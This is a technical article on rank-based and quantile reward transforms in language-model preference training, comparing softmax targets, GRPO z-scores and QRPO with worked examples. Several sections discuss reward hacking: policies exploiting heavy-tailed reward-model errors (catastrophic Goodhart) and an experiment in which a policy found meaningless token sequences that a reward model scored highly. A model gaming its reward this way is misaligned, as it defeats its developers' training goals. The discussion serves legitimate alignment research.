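# Rank-based reward transforms for preference training: robustness and the loss of magnitude

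## Reward scores, candidate groups and heavy-tailed errors

In preference training, a scorer, usually a second neural network called a reward model, gives each candidate response a number, the reward score, and the language model learns to produce more of what scores well. Before the language model learns from the scores, a rank-based reward transform replaces each one with a quantity that depends only on the response's place among other responses, such as its rank. The training signal for a third-place response is therefore the same whether it scored 0.01 or 100 below the first. This keeps one absurd score from dominating the training, but the signal loses some or all of the information about how much better one response is than another.

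### From pairwise choices to scores

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the choice to the scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response, $y^-$ the other response and $r$ the reward score. Training minimizes the average of $-\log P(y^+ \succ y^-)$ over the collected choices, a loss given in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025). When the two scores are equal, annotators are predicted to prefer either response with probability 0.5. The predicted probability that they prefer the higher-scoring response is 0.73 for a score difference of 1, 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.98 for a difference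 of 4.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because no annotator compared responses across prompts. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that getting a probability of correctness from a single score requires a separate calibration step.

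Within one prompt, the scores still hold ordinal information, which is the order of the responses, and cardinal information, which is the size of the gaps between them. Under Bradley–Terry the gaps are log-odds, so in theory they have a definite meaning, but a trained network may not get them right because the loss constrains large gaps least. When the reward model already separates a pair by 5 points in the right direction, the slope of the loss is $1-\sigma(5)$, about 0.007, and at 8 points it is 0.0003, so the data hardly push a gap of 5 towards 8 or back.

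Researchers test the gaps with the expected calibration error: they sort predictions into bins by predicted probability and average the distance between that probability and the frequency they observe. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, did this for reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model has to pick the best of four responses. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate too, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, where a small slip can ruin the whole response. Levels vary a great deal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% on the original RewardBench for a Qwen-2.5-32B baseline, against 10.6% for an ordinal probabilistic reward model of the same size and 5.2% for a further-tuned version. *WildReward*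 (2026) reports good calibration for its own models, after fitting a slope and an offset that convert score margins into probabilities. So gaps do carry information about confidence, but a gap of 2 from one reward model need not mean what a gap of 2 means from another. (Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go further and treat only the order as dependable.)

### Three routes from scores to updates

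Most preference training pursues one objective. The policy, meaning the language model under training, should earn a high expected reward without drifting far from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

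The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions over responses lie apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The best policy has a closed form, which Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

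A response's odds against another response depend exponentially on its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies those odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, even if the extra point is an error in the score.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches this optimum through pairwise labels. For two responses to the same prompt the awkward factor $Z(x)$ cancels, and under the best policy the reward gap equals

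$$u = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

DPO therefore puts $u$ in the place of the score difference and fits the policy directly to the choices, with the loss

$$\ell = -q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$$

where $q$ is the label: the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. Standard DPO uses hard labels, $q = 1$ or $q = 0$. A hard label made from two reward scores keeps only which one was higher, so ordinary DPO already discards magnitude, two responses at a time. A soft label keeps it, with $q = \sigma(R_1 - R_2)$: a gap of 0.1 gives 0.52 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The loss on a soft-labelled pair reaches its minimum where $\sigma(u) = q$, at a finite separation. Under a hard label it has no minimum, and the loss keeps rewarding a wider separation however wide it already is.

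Listwise training takes all $G$ candidates for a prompt, the group, at once. Its statistical basis is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing a winner from the group, removing it, and drawing again from the rest; with two candidates it reduces to Bradley–Terry. The first draw alone gives a softmax over the scores, and Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, uses it as the target distribution:

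$$q_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\beta_r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{R_j/\beta_r}}$$

A larger temperature $\beta_r$ flattens the target distribution $q$, so that it favours the highest-scoring response less strongly. In Wang's pairwise formulas the same symbol multiplies the rewards, so a larger value sharpens the preference instead. The log-ratios $\log\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ define the policy's own distribution over the group, and each response's log-probability moves in proportion to the difference between $q$ and that distribution at that response.

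Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from Shao and colleagues in 2024, has no target distribution. The current policy generates $G$ responses, the scorer rates them, and every response receives a signed weight, its advantage, which raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens. GRPO's advantage is the z-score of the reward within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

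Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the arbitrary zero point, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit. Neither operation changes the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards in the group. The algorithm also clips the size of each step and subtracts a KL penalty.

To see how the routes differ, suppose four responses, A to D, should score 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the scorer gives A a 10 and scores the others correctly. The table uses $\beta_r = 1$ and the standard deviation with divisor $G$.

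| Response | Correct score | Softmax target | z-score | Score with the error | Softmax target | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.03 | −1.34 | 10 | 0.9986 | 1.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | −0.45 | 1 | 0.0001 | −0.85 |
| C | 2 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.0003 | −0.57 |
| D | 3 | 0.64 | 1.34 | 3 | 0.0009 | −0.28 |

The softmax target puts almost all its weight on A and almost none on B, C and D. The z-score limits A's advantage, because no response in a group of $G$ can score above $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 here. But the error raises the mean enough to make D's advantage negative, so the update makes D, the best response, less likely. Hard pairwise labels are wrong for the three pairs that involve A and unaffected for the other three, and they would be the same if A had scored 3.01 instead of 10.

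Low outliers have a different effect. If A receives −10 instead, the softmax target barely changes (D's probability is 0.67), but the z-scores of B, C and D become 0.38, 0.57 and 0.76. GRPO then encourages all three, including the mediocre B, only because A's score is so low.

### Heavy tails

The tail of the score distribution determines how often a score like that 10 occurs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: a random quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if $e^{tx}P(X > x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every $t > 0$. This means the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Gaussian noise is light-tailed. A Gaussian error with standard deviation 1 exceeds 10 with a probability of about $10^{-23}$.

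The degrees of freedom $\nu$ control how heavy the tails of Student-t noise are. The variance is infinite for $\nu \le 2$, the mean does not exist for $\nu \le 1$, and the distribution approaches the Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. An error exceeds 10 about once in a thousand draws at $\nu = 3$, and about three times in a hundred at $\nu = 1$, which is the Cauchy distribution. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution. The normal draws spanned less than 10, while the Lomax draws included values around 400. Some simulations use a cruder method, drawing most errors from a narrow distribution and a few from a much wider one. Wang's default replaces 5% of the errors with draws that have a standard deviation of 10. This noise is formally light-tailed, but it corrupts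 at least one score in about a third of groups of eight.

Adding candidates to a group can raise the expected maximum score more when the tail is heavier. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study tails that fall like $e^{-x^\theta}$, where $\theta = 2$ is the Gaussian case and $\theta < 1$ is heavy. The expected maximum of $n$ such draws grows at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 8 candidates to 64 doubles the logarithm, which multiplies this term by about 1.4 for Gaussian scores and by 4 at $\theta = 0.5$.

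The KL penalty does not solve the problem, and Kwa and colleagues' proof explains why. Write the reward as true utility plus error, and let the policy shift a small share of its output, $c/t$, onto responses whose reward exceeds a large threshold $t$. Its mean reward rises by about $c$. The divergence it pays is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

For a Gaussian, the logarithm grows like $t^2/2$, so the required KL divergence increases with $t$. For a tail that falls like a power of $t$, the logarithm grows only like $\log t$, and the required divergence tends to zero. A policy can then achieve arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, with no gain in utility, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The closed form above also fails when the reference rewards have a heavy right tail, because $Z(x)$ is then infinite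 for every $\beta$.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this runaway. Ranks and quantiles are bounded by construction, so they prevent it too, but they do not correct the mistake, and A still ranks first in the example.

### Extreme scores in practice

Measured reward scores look less extreme than the simulated ones. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat and found a roughly normal distribution with a left skew. Their results for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would get misleadingly high scores, but found none worth exploiting, because a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward with a very large increase in divergence. Those reward models are now old, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues still describe common open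 reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Plots in *BEACON* (2025) show Nemotron reward scores that are near normal for most questions, with an occasional group of good responses and a few very low outliers, the pattern that distorts z-scores but not a softmax. Matrenok and colleagues, however, report a right tail in their own experiments.

Those measurements describe ordinary responses, but training produces responses fitted to the scorer. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. They fed the policy's token IDs directly into the reward model, a known attack that can find meaningless sequences with enormous scores. Under the usual KL penalty, the right tail of the rewards grew. The reward from the attacked model kept climbing, while the score from a separate reward model rose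 and then fell. The set-up is artificial, since a deployed pipeline would normally pass the prompt along with the text, but it shows that optimization itself can produce a heavy tail.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on ranks. They took an ordinary reward score, kept its sign, and raised its absolute value to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 before training. This stretches the extremes but preserves the order of any set of responses. At power 1, the training reward stayed fairly close to the score from a stronger reward model used for evaluation. At the higher powers, under the KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then collapsed. Because the rankings were unchanged, the distorted magnitudes alone caused the collapse. A method that uses only ranks would have received the same signal at all four powers for the same responses.

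Top scores can also be wrong with no heavy tail anywhere. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, ran six highly ranked reward models over 10,000 stored responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a generating model, all in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had the higher mean score, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance. If both kinds of score are Gaussian, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when the number of candidates reaches about

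$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the means and standard deviations of correct and wrong answers. A mean advantage three times the difference in standard deviations gives about 90 candidates. A ratio of two gives about 7, close to the group size of 8 that Choi and colleagues use for training, although the approximation is rough at such small numbers. In this regime the error sits in the order itself, at the top, where no rank transform can repair it.

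Some extreme scores are correct. On a hard programming task, seven responses may fail and one may work. With scores of 0 and 1, the working response receives a z-score of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, the largest value possible in a group of eight. A gibberish response that a reward model wrongly scores far above seven ordinary ones receives nearly the same z-score, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. A transform that ignores the size of score differences removes the effect of erroneous sizes but also discards the information in accurate ones, so whether it helps depends on which matters more.

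## Replacing rewards by their ranks within a group

The simplest rank-based transform keeps only the order of the rewards in a group. The scorer rates the $G$ responses, and the training code sorts them from the lowest reward, at rank $k=1$, to the highest, at rank $k=G$. In the softmax that produces the listwise target, the code then replaces each reward with a rank score $s_k$, a number fixed in advance for that rank. Because the rank scores are fixed, the target always contains the same $G$ probabilities, and the rewards determine only which response receives which probability.

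### Three sets of rank scores

Evenly spaced scores are the plainest choice. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, spread them from −1 to 1 to train a joke-writing model:

$$s_k = \frac{2(k-1)}{G-1} - 1$$

Evenly spaced values can cover different ranges. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives the common form in black-box optimization as $k/G - 0.5$. For a group of eight, these values span 0.875 instead of 2.

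Normal scores use the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, which returns the value below which a given share of the distribution lies:

$$s_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k-0.5}{G}\right)$$

The steps between neighbouring scores widen towards the ends. In a group of eight, the step is 0.31 between the two middle places and 0.65 between second place and first. Wang lists this transform as an alternative to raw rewards. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same normal quantiles as a template for training the scorer, rather than as replacements for the rewards. They penalize the scorer when its sorted scores for a group deviate from this template, which they prefer because it avoids both rigid spacing and too much emphasis on the tails.

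A third option replaces the normal distribution with the logistic one, whose inverse is the logit:

$$s_k = \log\frac{k-0.5}{G-k+0.5}$$

Its steps widen faster, from 0.50 in the middle to 1.24 at the top.

The 0.5 keeps the positions away from 0 and 1, where both inverse functions are infinite, as *Quantile-Scaled Bayesian Optimization Using Rank-Only Feedback* (2025) explains. That paper mentions $k/(G+1)$ as an alternative. Both formulas belong to the family $(k-c)/(G-2c+1)$, with $c=1/2$ and $c=0$ respectively. *Inhibitory control of frontal metastability sets the temporal signature of cognition*, a neuroscience paper, uses $c=3/8$. The choice of $c$ matters in small groups. With eight responses, going from $c=1/2$ to $c=0$ lowers the top normal score from 1.53 to 1.22 and, at temperature 1, lowers the best response's share of a logit-based target from 0.62 to 0.49.

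### Origins in statistics and evolution strategies

Normal scores come from rank statistics. In 1952 and 1953 Bartel van der Waerden published a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test converts the ranks of the observations to normal quantiles, so an extreme value affects the result only through its rank.

Machine learning researchers used ranks in evolution strategies, which can train a neural network without computing gradients through it. The algorithm makes many slightly different copies of the parameters, measures each copy's performance (its fitness), and moves the parameters towards the better copies, weighting each by its fitness. One extreme fitness value can therefore determine most of the step. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that this can cause premature convergence or numerical instability, and recommends "fitness shaping",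 an order-preserving transformation of the fitness values. In its experiments, shaping functions based on ranks worked best.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, gave the copy in $i$-th place, counting from the best of $n$, the weight

$$u_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{n}{2}+1)-\log i\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{n}{2}+1)-\log j\big)} - \frac{1}{n}$$

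With eight copies, the weights are 0.37, 0.16, 0.03 and −0.06 for the top four and −0.125 for each of the others, so the order within the bottom half has no effect. In their experience, the exact formula was not crucial as long as it was monotonic and used ranks, and a simple linear function would work. They also asked for the absolute values of the weights to sum to one, so that changing the formula would not also change the learning rate.

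*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Ranking the returns before each update removed the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to get stuck in a local optimum early on.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) objected to ranking rewards because it changes the direction of the update as well as its length, which makes it hard to tell what objective the algorithm is optimizing. The paper instead divided its steps by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes only their length. The objection also applies to language models. With evenly spaced scores, a response's expected score depends on how often it beats another response drawn from the same policy, so the same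 response gets a lower expected score as the policy improves. *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (2025) has this dependence by definition, because it replaces each fitness value with its quantile under the current search distribution.

### A clean group of eight

Suppose the rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6, all accurate. The table shows the rank scores, evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and the four targets at temperature $\beta_r = 1$.

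| Reward | Rank | Even score | Normal score | Logit score | Target, raw | Target, even | Target, normal | Target, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.53 | −2.71 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.71 | −0.89 | −1.47 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 3 | −0.43 | −0.49 | −0.79 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 4 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
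| 1.0 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1.6 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 2.71 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

This group has no outlier, yet the best response's share of the target ranges from 0.22 with raw rewards to 0.62 with logit scores. The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so its own distribution over the group initially gives every response 0.125. The first update pushes the best response up in proportion to its target minus 0.125, which is 0.09 with raw rewards and 0.49 with logit scores. If the policy ends up matching the target exactly, with its own temperature also at 1, it raises the odds of the best response against the worst by a factor of 4 with raw rewards, 7 with even scores, 22 with normal scores and 225 with logit scores.

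Much of the increase in the best response's share comes from rescaling the rewards. Dividing them by their standard deviation of 0.45 raises the share from 0.22 to 0.35 without any ranking. Normal scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.92, raise it only slightly more, to 0.39.

Raising the temperature can undo the sharpening. With $\beta_r$ at 1.53 for even scores, 2.41 for normal scores and 4.28 for logit scores, the best response's probability returns to 0.22 in each case, and all the other probabilities are within about 0.02 of their values in the raw target. Lowering the temperature can likewise sharpen the raw target. At a temperature of 0.19, raw rewards give the best response about the same probability as logit scores do at 1. An experiment that runs every method at temperature 1 therefore tests sharpness along with robustness, and a transform could win simply because the raw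 target was too flat for the task.

No single temperature makes the methods agree on every prompt. If the gaps in this group were five times as large, the raw target would give the best response 0.59. If they were one fifth as large, it would give 0.14. The rank targets would stay the same in both cases. A fair comparison requires tuning each method's temperature separately over the whole training set.

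Ajayi and Mitra ran into this problem with a model that writes jokes for headlines. An LLM judge rated 24 candidate jokes per headline by comparing them in pairs. One version of the model learned from softmax weights over the z-scores of these ratings, and another from softmax weights over evenly spaced ranks. On a test of 50 headlines, again judged by an LLM comparing jokes, the z-score version reached a rating of 1093 and the rank version 955, with confidence intervals far apart. They conclude that ranking threw away an important signal. But ranking also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.00 to 0.60, and they report a temperature of 1.0 and no retuning. A temperature of about 0.6 would have restored the original spread. The rank weights gave the best of the 24 jokes a weight of only 0.095, compared with 0.042 if all had counted equally, so flatter weights may explain some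 of the drop in rating. In the versions that wrote out their reasoning before the joke, ranking made almost no difference (950 against 957).

### What stays the same when the reward scale changes

Applying a strictly increasing function $f$ to the rewards does not change their ranks, because $R_i > R_j$ exactly when $f(R_i) > f(R_j)$. The function may shift the scale, stretch it or change it nonlinearly, and it can differ between prompts. Z-scores are also unaffected by shifts and stretches, but nonlinear changes can alter them.

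Cubing the eight rewards changes them to 0.008, 0.125, 0.216, 0.729, 1, 2.197, 2.744 and 4.096 but keeps their order. The best response's share of the raw target rises from 0.22 to 0.65, and its z-score rises from 1.46 to 1.96. The z-score of the response that scored 1.0 falls from 0.14 to −0.28, so GRPO would lower that response's probability instead of raising it. The rank scores and rank targets in the table do not change. This invariance is useful when the reward model's order is more reliable than its scale, or when a developer replaces one scorer with another that has different units.

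The invariance also means that the target doesn't depend on how close the rewards are. Dividing all eight rewards by 100 reduces the gap between the best and worst responses to less than 0.02, but the logit target still gives the best one 0.62. When rewards are this close, small random errors in the scorer can determine the ranking.

Another drawback of using ranks is that the comparison between two responses depends on the rest of the group. In the raw softmax, the best response's target is $e^{0.2}=1.22$ times that of the second-best, whatever else is in the group. With normal scores the ratio is 1.91, and adding a ninth response with a reward of 1.5, between the two, raises it to 2.73 even though the original pair's rewards are unchanged.

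### Ties and pass/fail rewards

Reward models with continuous outputs rarely give two different responses the same score. Rounded scores, scores that hit a ceiling and pass/fail checks do produce ties, and the transform then needs an extra rule for them. In a group of eight where one response passes and seven fail, the pass has rank 8 and a normal score of 1.53, while the failures share ranks 1 to 7.

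Tied items usually get their average rank, here 4, which has a normal score of −0.16. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use normal scores directly as GRPO advantages in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*. For ties, they average the scores of the seven places instead of their ranks, which gives −0.22 and keeps the group's total at zero. Another option is to assign the seven places at random. *Transforming RNA-Seq Data to Improve the Performance of Prognostic Gene Signatures* suggests a version of this for genes with many zero counts, by adding a little noise before ranking.

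Random tie-breaking is a poor fit for policy-gradient training. Three of the seven failures would get positive scores, as high as 0.89, so the update would make those failed responses more likely. Over many groups, the failures' scores would still average the same −0.22, but the random differences would add noise to every update. The problem is worse when all eight responses fail, because random tie-breaking would give equally bad responses scores from −1.53 to 1.53. Chen and colleagues set every advantage to zero in that case, so the prompt has no effect.

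When tied responses receive the average of their normal scores, replacing z-scores with normal scores in a pass/fail group only changes how much each prompt counts. Under either method, the group has only two different scores and they sum to zero over the group, so the number of passes fixes the ratio between them. The normal scores are therefore the z-scores multiplied by a constant. For one pass in eight, the z-scores are 2.65 and −0.38, the normal scores are 1.53 and −0.22, and the constant is 0.58. For four passes in eight, the constant is 0.77, so a prompt with a single success loses about a quarter of its weight compared with an evenly split one. Chen and colleagues present the lower maximum, 1.53 instead of 2.65, as protection against outliers, but a pass/fail group has no outlier to remove, and the lower maximum reduces the influence of a rare correct answer.

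They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, with eight responses per prompt. Replacing z-scores with normal scores, while keeping their separate scheme for weighting tokens, raised accuracy by 4.5 points on MMMU, 4.4 on MathVista and 6.05 on MathVision. The paper describes verifier rewards as often binary. If they were binary in this training too, the two versions differed only in how they weighted prompts, and four to six points would be a surprisingly large effect for such a small change. The ablation gives one accuracy per version and covers only the three benchmarks on which the full method did best. On WeMath, the full method scored 45.62, down from 54.10 before training.

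### Groups of two

With two responses, every symmetric rank transform reduces to one number, the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. At temperature 1, the winner's share of the target is 0.79 with normal scores, 0.88 with even scores from −1 to 1, and 0.90 with logit scores. Changing the temperature can turn any of these shares into any other. As the temperature goes to zero, the share goes to 1, which is the hard label of standard DPO. A hard pairwise label is therefore the zero-temperature limit of a rank transform at group size two, and like other rank transforms, it does not change under any strictly increasing rescaling of the rewards.

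At a temperature above zero, the target is a softened label with the same value for every pair. For a label of 0.90, the DPO loss under the logit target reaches its minimum at $u = \log 9$, about 2.2. The label would reflect confidence if it came from the reward gap, but here it is the same for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 100.

With two responses, GRPO discards magnitude too. The mean of two rewards lies halfway between them, and their standard deviation is half the gap, so the z-scores are always 1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalization then keeps only the sign of the difference. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) likewise finds that GRPO with two responses depends only on which one has the higher reward, as a pairwise preference does. With three or more responses, the two approaches differ because z-scores keep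 the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, while rank scores replace them with gaps set by rank alone.

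## Quantile rewards measured against a reference policy

Ranking responses within a group compares each one with the policy's other responses, so a given response ranks lower as the policy improves. A quantile reward instead compares it with a fixed population of responses from the reference policy to the same prompt. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues introduced in July 2025, samples $n$ responses per prompt from the reference policy and scores them before training. The reward of each training response is then the share of those $n$ scores that are no higher than its own. A response that scores at least as high as 17 of 20 reference responses gets a quantile reward of 0.85, regardless of the margins.

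DPO trains on pairs because the factor $Z(x)$ in the optimal policy cancels between two responses to the same prompt. QRPO trains on single responses, so it needs the value of $Z(x)$, which the quantile transform makes easy to calculate.

### The normalizing constant

Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the reference policy's rewards on prompt $x$. The quantile reward is

$$R_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\{R(x,y') \le R(x,y)\} = F(R(x,y))$$

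If the rewards are continuous, $R_q$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for responses drawn from the reference policy. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the quantile $F(R)$ is at most $\alpha$ exactly when $R \le F^{-1}(\alpha)$, which has probability $\alpha$ by the definition of $F$. A tenth of the reference responses therefore have $R_q \le 0.1$, whether the raw rewards are Gaussian, skewed or heavy-tailed.

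Since $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{R_q/\beta}$ over reference responses, it becomes an integral over the uniform distribution:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

The constant is the same for every prompt, reward model and reference policy. Taking logarithms in the closed form of the optimal policy then gives a target for each response, and QRPO minimizes the squared distance to it:

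$$\ell = \left(R_q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

The training responses can come from any source, including an existing dataset.

With raw rewards, $Z(x)$ can be infinite, and sampling cannot estimate it in practice even when the rewards are normally distributed. For a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate takes about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, or roughly $10^{43}$ (they give $10^{40}$). So many are needed because $Z(x)$ depends mostly on rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which almost never appear in a sample. A quantile is much easier to estimate. For a true quantile $q$, the standard error with $n$ reference responses is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is at most 0.16 when $n = 10$.

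### How far the optimal policy can move

With $\beta = 0.1$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,026 and $Z$ is about 2,203. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by $e^{10u}/2203$. For the best response this factor is 10.0, so no response can become more than about ten times as likely as under the reference policy, however high its raw score. The median response becomes about one-fifteenth as likely. The factor crosses 1 at $u = \beta\log Z = 0.77$, so the policy raises the probability of only the top 23% of reference responses.

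The mean quantile under the optimal policy is

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{1}{1-e^{-1/\beta}} - \beta \approx 1-\beta$$

so it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The KL divergence from the reference policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u]}{\beta} - \log Z = 9.000 - 7.697 = 1.30$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For small $\beta$ the cap is close to $1/\beta$ and the divergence is close to $\log(1/\beta) - 1$, which gives the values below.

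| $\beta$ | Largest increase in probability | Share of reference responses made more likely | Mean quantile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 23% | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 4.6% | 0.99 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 0.7% | 0.999 | 5.9 |
| 0.0003 | 3,333 times | 0.2% | 0.9997 | 7.1 |

These numbers hold for every prompt. With raw normal rewards of standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so a prompt with twice the standard deviation has four times the divergence. Quantile rewards remove this dependence on the scorer's units, but they also produce the same 1.3 nats of divergence on a prompt where all the reference responses are about equally good and their order is mostly noise.

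The formulas assume continuous rewards, so they don't hold for pass/fail rewards. Suppose the reference policy passes a test with probability $p$. Under QRPO's definition, a pass has quantile 1 and a failure has quantile $1-p$, so the gap between them is $p$. With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy passes 23% of the time. If ties counted as half a win, the gap would be 0.5 for every $p$, and the optimal policy would pass 94% of the time. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the frequency of each value and computing $Z(x)$ from those frequencies. This corrects $Z(x)$, but the gap is still small on hard prompts.

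### Maximizing the quantile maximizes the win rate

One objection to rank transforms was that they obscure what the algorithm is optimizing. With a fixed reference policy the objective is clear. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define a "calibrated reward", which is the quantile reward with ties counted as half:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y)>R(x,z)\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y)=R(x,z)\}\right]$$

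For a given response $y$, this is the probability of beating a random response from the reference policy. Averaging it over responses from the trained policy $\pi$ gives the probability that a random response from $\pi$ beats a random response from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[C(x,y)] = \Pr(\pi \text{ beats } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)$$

Maximizing the expected quantile under a KL penalty is therefore the same as maximizing the win rate against the reference policy under that penalty, with the reward model as judge. The mean quantile of 0.9 at $\beta = 0.1$ is a 90% win rate. Maximizing the expected raw reward is a different goal and can favour a different policy. "Calibrated" here means uniform under the reference policy, not that score gaps predict human choices accurately.

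### Catastrophic Goodhart with a bounded reward

In Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic Goodhart argument, heavy-tailed errors let a policy raise its mean reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose all responses are equally good and the errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About one response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that devotes 0.1% of its output to such responses raises its mean reward by about 1.5, close to one standard deviation, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. With a threshold of a million and a share of one in a million, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.00003 nats.

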